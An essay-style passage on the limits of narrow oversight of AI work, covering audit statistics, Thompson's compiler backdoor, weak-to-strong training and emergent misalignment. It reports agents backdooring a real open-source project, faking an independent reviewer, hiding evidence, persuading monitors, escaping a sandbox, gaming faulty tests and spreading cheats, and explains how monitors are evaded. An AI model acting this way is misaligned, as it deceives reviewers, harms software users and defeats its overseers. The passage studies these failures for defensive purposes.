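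The search for further incidents also started with too narrow a scope. According to a later assessment by Anthropic (2026), the company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought a model could have reached the internet. It then found more transcripts that belonged in this group, and these contained a fourth incident. Anthropic widened the search to 481 million transcripts. A first pass picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those without finding anything else as serious. A better reviewer could not have found the fourth incident in the first search, because that search left out the transcripts that contained it.

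### Between the pieces: harm split into harmless parts

The payroll company's cap on payments has a gap of this kind. The function that the model proved correct never returns more than $5,000, but if employee 99999 is due $9,000, the program can call it once for $5,000 and again for the remaining $4,000. The employee then receives the full amount, even though the proof is valid and both payments obey the cap. The company should have capped the monthly total, which depends on every payment made that month.

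Some properties carry over from the parts to the whole. If nothing in a program's files or libraries can open a network connection, the program can't open one either. Secrecy and limits on totals don't carry over, so an overseer has to examine the parts together. Checking every combination soon becomes impractical, since 100 changes form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three.

Early research on this problem dealt with requests to chatbots. In *LLM Censorship* (2023), Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues argued that a filter that judges each answer separately can't stop a user from assembling a forbidden answer out of permitted ones. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt tested a related idea in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024). They gave the difficult but innocent-looking parts of a task to a capable model that refuses harmful requests, and the rest to a weaker model that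 is less likely to refuse. Together, the models produced harmful results, such as insecure code, much more often than either did alone, so a developer who tested each one separately would have underestimated the danger.

The natural remedy is to judge the whole sequence. In 2025 Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues tested a monitor that considers all of a user's requests so far whenever a new one arrives, and found that even a small, cheap model could do this well with a carefully written prompt. Tests of code reviewers have moved in the same direction, including *PRWeaver* and OpenAI's trials of Auto-review on whole sequences of actions. But a monitor can combine only the parts it sees, and if a user splits a task between two companies' models, neither company's monitor sees all of it.

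Separate AI agents can also combine their work without a human planning it. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) saw this happen in July 2026 while testing how well models can attack simulated computer networks. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an agent that left public messages on the code-sharing site GitHub, offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge. It also left instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them. Someone reading only a later run would see an agent come across some useful accounts, and would need the earlier run to learn that another agent had prepared them.

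### In the trusted base: Thompson's compiler

A reviewer who reads all of a program's source code still depends on the compiler. Ken Thompson's Turing Award lecture, published in 1984 as *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, describes a compiler that adds a backdoor whenever it compiles the login program. The login program's source code stays clean, so reading it does not reveal the backdoor.

A suspicious reader might still find the trick in the compiler's own source code. But people normally use the old version of a compiler to compile the new one. Thompson's compiler recognises its own source code and adds the trick to each new version of itself. The attacker can then delete the trick from the source code, and the backdoor will still pass from one version to the next. Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code could protect people from using untrusted code.

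Software developers have since found two partial answers. The first is reproducible builds, a set of practices which ensure that anyone who compiles the same source code with the same tools gets an identical file. Several people can then build a program independently and compare their results with the file that users download, which exposes a file that somebody altered after compilation. This doesn't expose Thompson's trick if everyone uses the same corrupted compiler, because they all get the same backdoored file. It also would not have stopped the xz attack if everyone had started from the same compromised archive.

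In the 2000s, David A. Wheeler developed an answer that deals with the compiler itself. Suppose you suspect compiler A, which was built by compiling its source code with itself. To check it, you need that source code and an unrelated compiler, T.

1. Use T to compile A's source code. Call the result A₁.
2. Use A₁ to compile the same source code again. Call the result A₂.
3. Compare A₂ with A, bit for bit.

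A₁ will look different from A because T translates code in its own way. But if T translates faithfully, A₁ does what A's source code specifies, so A₂ is the file that a faithful version of A would produce from that source code. A₂ will therefore be identical to A if A is also faithful and compiling the same code always gives the same result, but the two will differ if A contains Thompson's trick. Wheeler applied the method to the widely used GNU C compiler, with an Intel compiler as T.

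T can be slow or old, and it may even have its own backdoors, provided they don't affect this job in the same way as A's. An attacker therefore has to corrupt two unrelated compilers in a coordinated way. That is much harder than corrupting one, although the false Collatz proof showed that someone can beat two independently written checkers at once. A successful comparison shows only that the compiler matches its source code, so somebody still has to check that code for openly written backdoors.

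An AI reviewer is also part of the trusted base, and unlike a compiler, it can be persuaded by the work it reviews. Anthropic tested whether its monitors would have caught the break-ins it had disclosed. In the case that worried the company most, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository from which most Python software is installed, and 15 systems installed it. In its reasoning, the model wrote repeatedly that the internet it could reach was a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was real. A new set of monitors that read this reasoning after the fact would have missed the incident because the reasoning convinced them too.

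The same monitors caught the other incidents. Separate monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught this kind of behaviour. However, the result complicates the case for judging whole sequences. A monitor that reads a model's explanations has more evidence about what the model is doing, but the model can also use those explanations to persuade the monitor.

### Around the check: the Mythos 5 pull request

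AISI's tests in July also produced an unusually detailed record of an AI agent putting pressure on human reviewers. The agent, which ran on Mythos 5, had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. To measure the model's full capabilities, AISI had given it internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) explains that the agent mistook myNetwork, a real open-source network scanner, for a way into the simulated network. It opened a GitHub account and proposed a change to the program. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) reports that the change combined a working bug fix with hidden malware that would not run during the project's automatic tests. If the maintainer had accepted the change,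 the malware would have reached anyone who later installed the program.

Reuters (2026) reports that Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas, spotted the problem. When he posted a public warning, the agent replied that the change was harmless. It then created a second account, posing as an engineer in Germany, to agree with the first. Demir began to wonder whether he was accusing someone unfairly. After running the code in an isolated environment and asking Claude for a second opinion, he stood by his warning, and the maintainer rejected the change.

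Demir and the maintainer could see the proposed code and the public comments, which turned out to be enough. They could not see that a single agent controlled both accounts, or even that they were dealing with an AI. According to a summary of the agent's reasoning in a diagram from AISI's technical report, which Willison reproduces, the agent planned to post the second comment a few minutes after the first so that it would look independent. Its first account then thanked the second for its "independent verification". The agent also rewrote the history of its proposed change to remove the evidence, so anyone who arrived later would have seen a cleaner version than Demir did.

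A maintainer who mistakes an account controlled by a change's author for an independent reviewer will be too confident that the change is safe. Suppose the maintainer thinks the change is as likely to be malicious as not. If an honest reviewer approves 90% of harmless changes and 30% of malicious ones, that reviewer's approval lowers the chance that the change is malicious from 50% to 25%. An account that the author controls would approve the change either way, so its approval should leave the chance at 50%.

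AISI could have read the agent's reasoning and seen both accounts, but nobody was watching the test as it ran. The activity began on 25 July. On 28 July, AISI's security staff noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The alert came from general security monitoring, which was not designed to follow the agents' behaviour. The team running the test reviewed the agent's activity, found the proposed change to myNetwork and shut everything down within an hour of the alert.

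AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, most during one long effort by a single agent. AISI found no evidence that the actions caused harm. It warns against reading too much into a few events under unusual conditions, and it can't tell when the agent understood that its targets were real. But it also acknowledges that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on people being vigilant. In one case, a student stood by a warning that a less stubborn person might have withdrawn.

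Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic models went on a hacking spree* reports that Anthropic first said it was working with AISI to find out how the model had understood its situation. At the end of August, Anthropic attributed this case and its own incidents to poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it carry on, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The company's detailed assessment in September covers only its own four incidents and leaves the AISI case for later.

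People can also overrule a check that has worked. Before these incidents, Anthropic had been using automated monitors to find faulty training tasks, including ones where a model could score highly by cheating. By spring 2026 the company was creating tasks faster than its staff could review the flagged ones. In some cases reviewers dismissed correct flags as false positives, and the faulty tasks stayed in training longer than they should have. Anthropic suspects that such tasks contributed to the models' behaviour in the incidents. Measuring the monitors' recall would not have revealed this, because the monitors had found the faults. To know how much harm gets through, a company has to measure the monitors together with the people who act on their flags.

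### Questions that nobody asks

A backdoor has to exist somewhere in the program, the compiler or the weights, but some harm comes from something the model never considered, which leaves nothing for a reviewer to find. The alignment researcher John Wentworth raised this objection to oversight in general in *Oversight Misses 100% of Thoughts The AI Does Not Think* (johnswentworth, 2022).

In the discussion below the post, Wentworth separates three problems. First, people may fail to ask an AI whether they would be happy with the results of its plan. Second, if they do ask, its answer may have little to do with what it knows, because nobody knows how to train a model to search its own knowledge for the answer to a question and report what it finds. Third, people may not know which questions matter. Asking "Will we be happy with the outcome?" misses effects that people would hate if they noticed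 them but never will notice, and the AI would not need to hide these effects because nobody is looking for them.

Wentworth compares this to a dispute over a local policy between a skilled political operator and a few dozen much less capable opponents. The opponents might organise a protest, but the operator ignores it and quietly persuades the one or two officials who will make the decision. The protesters lose, though no one deceived them, because they weren't watching those officials.

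A commenter called Buck replied that this is a less likely route to disaster than deliberate deception. People will try to notice if an AI is seizing power, and the most obvious reason they would fail is that the AI is trying to stop them, which requires it to think about what they will notice. Alignment researcher Rohin Shah made a similar point about AIs running on computers that people supervise and can switch off. Such an AI would have to pass over easier plans that would give it away, such as asking for more resources. Either it is thinking about how to avoid discovery, or its training taught it to avoid those plans, and an overseer might have noticed that during training.

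Another exchange was about why an AI that can design a working fusion generator could not also say whether people would like the result. One answer was that a generator either produces power or doesn't, which gives a clear training signal, and no such signal exists for whether people will be happy. A commenter called William_S suggested training a model to critique plans and rewarding a critique when it makes people unhappy with the plan's outcome. The critiques could raise questions the overseer would not have thought of. William_S conceded that the model might learn to make good plans sound bad, so people would need another method, such as a debate between models, to tell honest critiques from misleading ones.

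A commenter called leogao gave the most useful reply for sorting actual cases, distinguishing three ways an AI could cause a catastrophe. It may intend the harm and hide it. It may know that its plan has a harmful side effect and not care, in which case finding out what the AI knows would reveal the danger. Or it may not realise that the harm will happen, in which case even a perfectly honest AI could not warn anyone.

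The attack on myNetwork belongs to the first kind. The agent thought explicitly about how its comments would look, and anyone reading its reasoning at the time would have seen this, which fits Buck's view better than Wentworth's. But AISI's staff also failed to ask an important question, which fits Wentworth's view better. Their instructions did not forbid the agent to deceive real people, because the need to forbid this had not been clear with earlier models.

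For narrow oversight, the objection applies mainly to omissions. Suppose the payroll model never considers that two employees might share a bank account, and the program pays only one of them. A reviewer searching for suspicious lines of code will find none. A specification that states what must be present, such as a payment to every employee on the list, can catch this even if the model never thought about shared accounts. But the specification covers only the requirements the overseer thinks to include.

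### Whether the list of attacks has to be complete

In an online discussion of Christiano's informed oversight problem, one participant suggested that an overseer could inspect a model repeatedly during training and look for attacks as they develop. Many attacks depend on the model knowing something that the overseer doesn't, so an overseer who knows everything the model knows would be safe from those. A critic replied that ruling out one class of attacks hardly helps, because a strong argument would have to list every possible class and show that the overseer catches each one.

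The first participant agreed, but thought the list might be unnecessary. The overseer could approve only models it can verify to be transparent, meaning open to inspection. If it was unsure about a model, the developers would train that model further until it became easier to understand. This reverses the burden of proof, since an attack that nobody has thought of fails by default.

But such an overseer rejects a lot of good work. Some actions have good results for reasons that are very hard to discover, and an AI that could never take them would be much less useful. It is also unclear what "only approve what you understand" means in practice, because every action has some consequences that people understand and some that they don't.

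The cases in this section mostly support the critic's view of lists of forbidden behaviour. Schneier (2026) read the instructions AISI gave its agents and concluded, in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, that the models had found loopholes in the rules without breaking any. This is probably not the whole explanation. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible within its intended limits, but AISI notes that agents also misbehaved in runs where they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

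The agent's persistence also supports the critic. According to The Hacker News, it replaced its malware twice after people had caught it. It also sent deceptive emails to two developers and planted hidden instructions for AI coding tools. Blocking any one of these routes would have helped little, because the agent switched repeatedly. Ruling out a class of attacks that accounts for 90% of past incidents reduces the risk by 90% only if attackers don't switch to something else.

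But the same case shows that a complete list is sometimes unnecessary. All 19 actions took place on the live internet. If AISI had blocked every site except the few the agents needed for downloading tools, it would probably have prevented nearly all of them, without anyone predicting fake engineers or messages between agents. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to allow no outside connection by default except to the model itself. It also asks them to state in every prompt what the model may and may not do, so they still write a list but no longer rely on it alone.

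The payroll company can get a similar benefit by choosing a property that describes a harm instead of a method of attack. Its monitor stops any payment to an account other than the one on file, whether the attacker used a corrupted compiler, a tampered archive or a pair of innocent-looking changes. A list of harms is shorter than a list of attacks and easier for the company's staff to write, but it can still be incomplete. For example, an attacker who adds an invented employee to the file can collect a salary at an account that the monitor accepts.

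Rejecting everything by default also depends on the barrier holding. In another incident that summer, OpenAI's models escaped from a sealed test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability. Anthropic's partners now have to let each model try to break out of the sandbox, under close supervision and without internet access, before the real test.

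## What the checked part says about the rest

Some of a model's work remains unchecked however an overseer divides it up, but the results of a check can still be evidence about the unchecked part. If the overseer picked the checked items at random, they can use the results to estimate an upper limit on how many faults the rest is likely to contain. If developers train the model on the checked work, its behaviour on unchecked work may also improve or worsen.

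### How much a random audit catches

Suppose the payroll company has an expert read a random 5% of the changes that the model makes to its code, and the expert recognises 80% of the harmful ones. If q is the share audited and r is the expert's recall, the audit catches any particular harmful change with probability qr, which is 4% here. It misses all of k harmful changes with probability (1 − qr)ᵏ, so the chance of catching at least one is

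1 − (1 − qr)ᵏ.

| Harmful changes | Chance of catching at least one | Average number that get through |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 0.96 |
| 10 | 34% | 9.6 |
| 17 | 50% | 16.3 |
| 50 | 87% | 48 |
| 100 | 98% | 96 |

The audit is good at revealing that a model repeatedly adds harmful code, but it is nearly useless against a single backdoor. It also removes very little of the harm directly. It catches an average of two out of 50 harmful changes, so a catch is mainly a reason to go back and read everything else.

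The formula assumes that the expert's misses are independent. If all 50 changes contain the same backdoor, and the expert either always or never recognises backdoors of that kind, the chance of catching one drops from 87% to 74%. Reading more of the code could raise that chance to at most 80%.

### What a clean sample shows

If the expert reads n randomly chosen changes and finds nothing wrong, the rule of three puts the rate of harmful changes below about 3/n with 95% confidence. If the true rate is p, the chance that all n changes are clean is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−pn), which falls to 5% when pn is about 3. After 300 clean changes, the company can be fairly confident that fewer than 1% of all changes are harmful.

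The rule assumes that the expert never misses a fault. If the expert catches only a fraction r of faults, the limit rises to 3/(rn), which is 1.25% for this expert. If the model makes 10,000 changes, up to about 125 of them could still be harmful.

Both calculations fail if the model can tell which items the company will check. Suppose the expert only reads changes delivered on weekdays, and the model plants backdoors only at weekends. The expert will find no backdoors, however many weekday changes they read, even if every weekend change contains one. The company can prevent this by waiting until the model has delivered all the changes and then drawing its sample from them, just as Alice flipped her coins only after Bob had committed to his matrix. Staged tests are harder to protect, because a model may notice that a scenario is artificial and behave differently in real use.

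### Low-stakes and high-stakes decisions

Whether a low average rate of harm is good enough depends on how much damage one decision can do. Christiano's post *Low stakes alignment* calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions, and care only about average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the model. The AI systems must also be unable to corrupt their own training quickly or seize control of resources.

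Christiano's formal version uses ρ for the most that a single decision can cost, T for the total number of decisions, and a delay d, the number of decisions before retraining can respond to a mistake. The goal is to keep the total loss, compared with a well-behaved model, within a constant multiple of

ρd√T.

Because √T grows more slowly than T, the limit on the average loss per decision shrinks over time. Suppose the constant is 1, a bad decision costs at most $100, and retraining lags by 100 decisions. After a million decisions, the limit is $10 per decision. After 10,000 decisions, it is $100, which guarantees nothing new because no decision can cost more than that.

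This argument depends on having an accurate way to judge each decision. The known proofs also cover only convex training problems, which are mathematically simple and don't include training neural networks. Christiano expects something similar to hold for neural networks.

For the payroll company, a salary paid to the wrong account is a low-stakes mistake if the bank can reverse it. The audit may miss the first few, but it will probably find the pattern before the losses become serious. A transfer that empties the company's account is a high-stakes mistake, and a 4% chance of catching it is not enough. The company needs to check every such transfer or cap the size of transfers. A cap turns some high-stakes decisions into low-stakes ones, which the company can oversee by sampling.

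Christiano warns that a low-stakes world isn't necessarily safe. If people can't understand what an AI is doing, things could get worse in many small steps. An audit would not help, because the auditors would miss nearly all the harmful steps no matter how many steps they examined.

### Specialists who can only rule answers out

Recall can also be low because a question needs more expertise than any one person has. A cardiologist may not know what is wrong with a patient but can still rule out heart disease. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to estimate a model's accuracy from such judgements.

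Each question has K possible answers, one for each specialist's field. The overseer picks one answer at random and asks the specialist in that answer's field whether it is correct. If the specialist says yes, the overseer learns the right answer. If not, the overseer learns only that this answer is wrong, which the researchers call a complementary label.

Suppose there are four options and the overseer collects 300 complementary labels. The model gave one of the ruled-out answers 30 times and avoided them 270 times, or 90% of the time. Its accuracy isn't 90%, because a wrong answer can avoid the ruled-out option by luck. If the model is right, it always avoids that option. If it is wrong, it has chosen one of three wrong options, and the specialist has ruled out one of those three at random, so it avoids it two times out of three. If A is the model's accuracy and q̂ is the share of questions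 on which it avoided the ruled-out option, then on average

q̂ = A + (1 − A) × 2/3, so A = 3q̂ − 2.

The estimated accuracy is therefore 3 × 0.9 − 2, or 70%. A model that guessed at random would avoid the ruled-out option 75% of the time, and the formula would correctly give an accuracy of 25%. For K options the estimate is (K − 1)q̂ − (K − 2), where q̂ is the measured rate at which the model avoids the ruled-out option. This estimate is unbiased, meaning its errors average out to zero over many samples.

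Complementary labels give a larger margin of error than the same number of known answers. With K options and accuracy A, it takes 1 + (K − 2)/A complementary labels on average to match the precision of one known answer. This is about four labels with four options and 70% accuracy, but 71 with 16 options and 20% accuracy. Yin and colleagues therefore combine complementary labels with any known answers the overseer has, giving more weight to the more precise estimate.

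Tests of the method used small OpenAI models and 300 labels of each kind (120 for the science questions). In the table, the figure after ± is the typical standard error of a single run.

| Test | Accuracy by the full answer key | Estimate from known answers | Estimate from ruled-out answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 78.0% | 78.3% ± 2.4 | 77.0% ± 8.0 |
| Medical exam (MedQA) | 92.7% | 92.9% ± 1.5 | 92.7% ± 2.7 |
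| Graduate science (GPQA) | 59.5% | 64.2% ± 4.4 | 59.2% ± 9.4 |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 44.2% | 47.6% ± 2.9 | 48.4% ± 7.7 |

The estimates were close on average but much less certain. On a small set of Japanese financial reports, where the model chose among 16 industries, the standard error was larger than the estimate itself. The researchers also used complementary labels to guide an automatic search for better ways of organising AI agents, and the resulting systems beat hand-designed ones on three tests.

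The researchers generated the labels in these experiments from known answers rather than asking specialists, so every ruling was correct and no two fields overlapped. Real specialists make mistakes, and the formula magnifies them. If specialists wrongly rejected the right answer one time in ten, the formula would estimate a true accuracy of 70% as 64%. The method also requires questions with a fixed list of answers, exactly one of them correct. The overseer has to choose the specialist at random, because asking whoever seems most relevant would bias the estimate.

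The result is encouraging for narrow oversight because judgements that each cover only one field can be combined into a measurement of the whole answer. But it measures average accuracy, so the overseer still doesn't know which answers are wrong. A backdoor that affects one answer in a million would have no visible effect on the estimate.

### Learning from a weaker supervisor

Sampling measures a model's behaviour without changing it. Some researchers hope to go further and train a model on work that people can judge, so that it also behaves well on work they can't. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) describes an early OpenAI experiment on a related question, whether a strong model can learn from a weak supervisor without picking up its mistakes.

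They first trained a small model on correct answers, then had it label new examples, with many errors. A much larger model learned from these labels. A second copy of the larger model learned from correct answers, to show what it could do with perfect supervision. Their measure of success is the performance gap recovered:

(student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor).

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student scores 75%, and a copy of the student trained with perfect supervision scores 90%, the student has recovered half the gap between the supervisor and that copy. A student that only imitated its supervisor would score 60% and recover none of the gap.

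On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when its supervisor was about as capable as GPT-2. An extra training term that rewarded the student for confidently disagreeing with its supervisor raised recovery to nearly 80%. In chess puzzles, students recovered more than 40% when the supervisor was only slightly weaker, but almost nothing with the weakest supervisors. Students recovered about 10% when predicting which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. This task is closest to everyday oversight, since developers use such predictions to train chatbots.

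Students also learned some of their supervisors' errors. When the gap in ability was large, a student's accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the training examples. Burns and colleagues caution that their setting may have been too easy. The strong models had already been trained on a lot of human writing on tasks like these, whereas a superhuman model's knowledge may be harder to draw out. Human errors may also be easier for a superhuman model to imitate than smaller models' errors were for these models.

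Later work has improved the method without closing the gap. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) proves that, in its mathematical model, training on biased weak labels doesn't converge on the right answer even with unlimited data. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) uses several weak supervisors and lets the student learn how much weight to give each. The student usually gave the most weight to the best supervisor without being told which one that was. *Trust Functions* (2026) tries to predict from a weak supervisor's internal state when its labels are reliable. According to the paper, students still do worse than models trained on correct answers, and errors grow sharply when new examples differ from the old ones.

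The weak supervisors labelled everything, often wrongly, whereas a narrow overseer may judge one part correctly and the rest not at all. That is closer to what Burns and colleagues call easy-to-hard generalization, where the supervisor labels easy examples reliably and leaves the hard ones unlabelled. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) explores a different approach, labelling training examples by how they were evaluated in the hope that the model will learn how to behave under stronger oversight than it has experienced. Only two small proof-of-concept experiments have tested this so far.

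Good results on the checked tasks don't guarantee good behaviour elsewhere. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, built language models that do well on their training tasks but fail by design on other kinds of task or at other times. This shows that such failures are possible, but not how common they are in models that weren't built to fail.

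### From insecure code to broad misbehaviour

Bad behaviour can spread from one narrow task to many others. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, training it further on examples of an assistant writing insecure code without warning the user. The model's answers to questions unrelated to code then included praise for Nazis, dangerous medical advice and a wish to take over the world. A model trained on secure code didn't do this. Researchers call the effect emergent misalignment.

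The best-known figure for emergent misalignment, a rate of about 20%, comes from eight questions that the researchers chose because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions selected in advance, the rate was 6%. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) repeated the experiment with 240 prompts and two training runs for each open model. It confirmed the effect in GPT-4o, but only 2 of 12 open models showed the effect in both runs, and those two had more than 200 billion parameters each. If larger models are more susceptible, the low overall rate is not very reassuring, since the most capable models tend to be large.

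Schreiber and Goldstein also found that the models usually learned the coding task before they became misaligned. In five of the seven runs where misalignment appeared, stopping training early would have avoided it while preserving at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task. But when given adversarial prompts, the early-stopped version of one large model behaved much like the fully trained version.

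Other researchers doubt the effect is as robust as it first seemed. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that it depends heavily on minor features of the training data. For instance, a few good examples seemed to correct a misaligned model almost at once, but this apparent correction was largely due to the length of the responses. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), the effect appears across many kinds of model and training method, but researchers still disagree about why such narrow data changes models so much.

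### Learning to cheat the check

The experimenters chose the insecure code deliberately, but a similar effect can begin with an ordinary training task that has a faulty check. In reward hacking, a model earns a high score by exploiting flaws in the grading instead of doing the work. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models that learned to do this on the company's real coding tasks also misbehaved elsewhere, sabotaging safety research, cooperating with malicious users and pretending to share their developers' aims.

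In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced the effect in an open model, Llama 3.3 70B. They gave it 103 programming problems with incorrect tests that no honest solution could pass. Hints in the prompt described two ways to cheat: stopping the program before the tests ran, or returning the expected answers directly. During training, the model learned to cheat almost every time.

The researchers then put the model in unrelated situations. In one, it could blackmail someone to stop the company from installing a system that would detect misbehaviour. In another, it could invent a legal violation by a colleague to gain more influence. Misbehaviour rose as the model learned to cheat, but not in training runs where it never learned to.

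The most effective remedy in both studies was inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that the cheat is acceptable. One prompt Jose and Stastny used included the sentence "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case." The model still learned to cheat, but elsewhere it behaved about as well as models that had never cheated. A plausible explanation is that the model no longer learns to associate its own behaviour with breaking rules.

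Jose and Stastny also tried to teach this attitude in advance by training the model on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as useful and acceptable. The model came to endorse this view and defended it in debates. But when it later learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than a model that had never seen the documents. An overseer who checked only what the model said about reward hacking would have wrongly concluded that the training had worked.

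The evidence on this remedy is also mixed. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two small models trained with a similar prompt almost stopped cheating once the experimenters removed the prompt. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, found no measurable benefit in their replication at AISI, though they agreed with a commenter that low rates of misbehaviour and wide error bars made the result hard to interpret. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites earlier tests in which the method made two of six models more willing to misbehave on request. Learning to cheat doesn't always make a model broadly misaligned, and it didn't in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*.

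For narrow oversight, the experiments mainly show a risk of using a check as a training signal. If the check has a loophole, training may teach the model to exploit it and also worsen behaviour that the check never covered. The experiments don't show the reverse, that rewarding good behaviour on a well-checked part improves the rest. When Jose and Stastny closed the loopholes, the model avoided the harm from learning to cheat, which is a much weaker result than an improvement in unchecked behaviour.

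### Misbehaviour that standard tests miss

Some remedies for misalignment only hide it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless. The model gave no misaligned answers to a set of standard questions. But when the researchers changed "I feel bored on a road trip" to "I feel bored on a fishing trip", 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

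They found the same pattern with insecure code. When insecure code made up 20% of the training data and harmless conversations made up the rest, fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers to ordinary questions were misaligned. Asking the model to format its answer as Python code raised this to 22.3%. Training a model on 10,000 good examples after the insecure code didn't fully remove the effect either. Inoculation prompting left a similar weakness, and a prompt that meant the opposite of the inoculation prompt could sometimes trigger the bad behaviour.

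These models have something close to a backdoor that nobody planted. By the rule of three, a tester who gets 300 clean answers to standard questions can say that the rate of bad answers to such questions is probably below 1%. It is easy to misuse the rule by applying this limit to questions about fishing, which the sample didn't include. A random sample of real users' questions would be better, but it would have to be very large. If one question in 1,000 is about the sea and the model answers 8.7% of those badly, the tester needs about 34,000 questions for a 95% chance of seeing at least one bad answer.

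Dubiński and colleagues still consider the remedies useful because they often eliminate misbehaviour in ordinary contexts and reduce it in others. The triggers resembled the bad examples in the training data, so an overseer who knows what that data contained has some idea of where to look for misbehaviour.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Even if a company never trains its models, the result of one check may affect other work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied AI agents that could see one another's code. The study included 17 experiments and 20,111 agents, counting each working session as an agent. It used the ordinary released versions of six commercial models, with no further training.

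Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test. The instructions told it not to write code just to pass a test, and to report any task it couldn't complete as specified. An honest agent therefore either failed the faulty test or reported the task. In the team experiments, agents could also open a shared record of their teammates' submissions. An automatic check had labelled each submission "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it didn't.

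Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, compared with 4% of those who had seen only honest work. When the record also showed that an audit had later reversed the acceptance, the share of agents who copied the cheat fell from 96% to 68%.

One sentence in the instructions could make many more agents cheat, even without an example to copy. When the instructions told single agents that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated. Without that sentence, 4 of 68 team agents with an empty record cheated. The sentence was true and described an ordinary narrow check, but the agents seem to have treated it as permission.

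Catching cheats did not stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment by Vaid, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. The cheats stayed in the record, nearly all marked as rejected, and 34% of the agents who saw them cheated anyway. A rejected cheat still shows other agents a method that works. Removing cheats from the record might help more than labelling them, but Vaid did not test this.

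The cheating partly carried over to new work. Agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a second problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% of those who had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference almost disappeared (39% against 32%). In networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours, one planted cheater was enough to make cheating spread. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But on the networks' second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

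Warnings from honest agents worked well if they came early. In one set of teams, the number of cheats fell from 61 out of 80 to 12 after one warning in the team chat, and to 2 after a second. Once the record showed that a cheat had been accepted, however, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests.

The numbers may not apply to other models or kinds of work. Most of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test that no honest solution could pass. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a cheat that had been accepted. But Vaid notes that in another team's study, an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

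A small audit may also miss cheating until other agents have copied it. If the payroll company checks 5% of the work and detects 80% of the cheats in what it checks, it has a 4% chance of catching the first cheat. If 50 agents copy that cheat, the company will probably catch at least one, but by then there are 51 to find and remove. The company would therefore gain more by checking work before other agents can see it than by checking a larger share afterwards.
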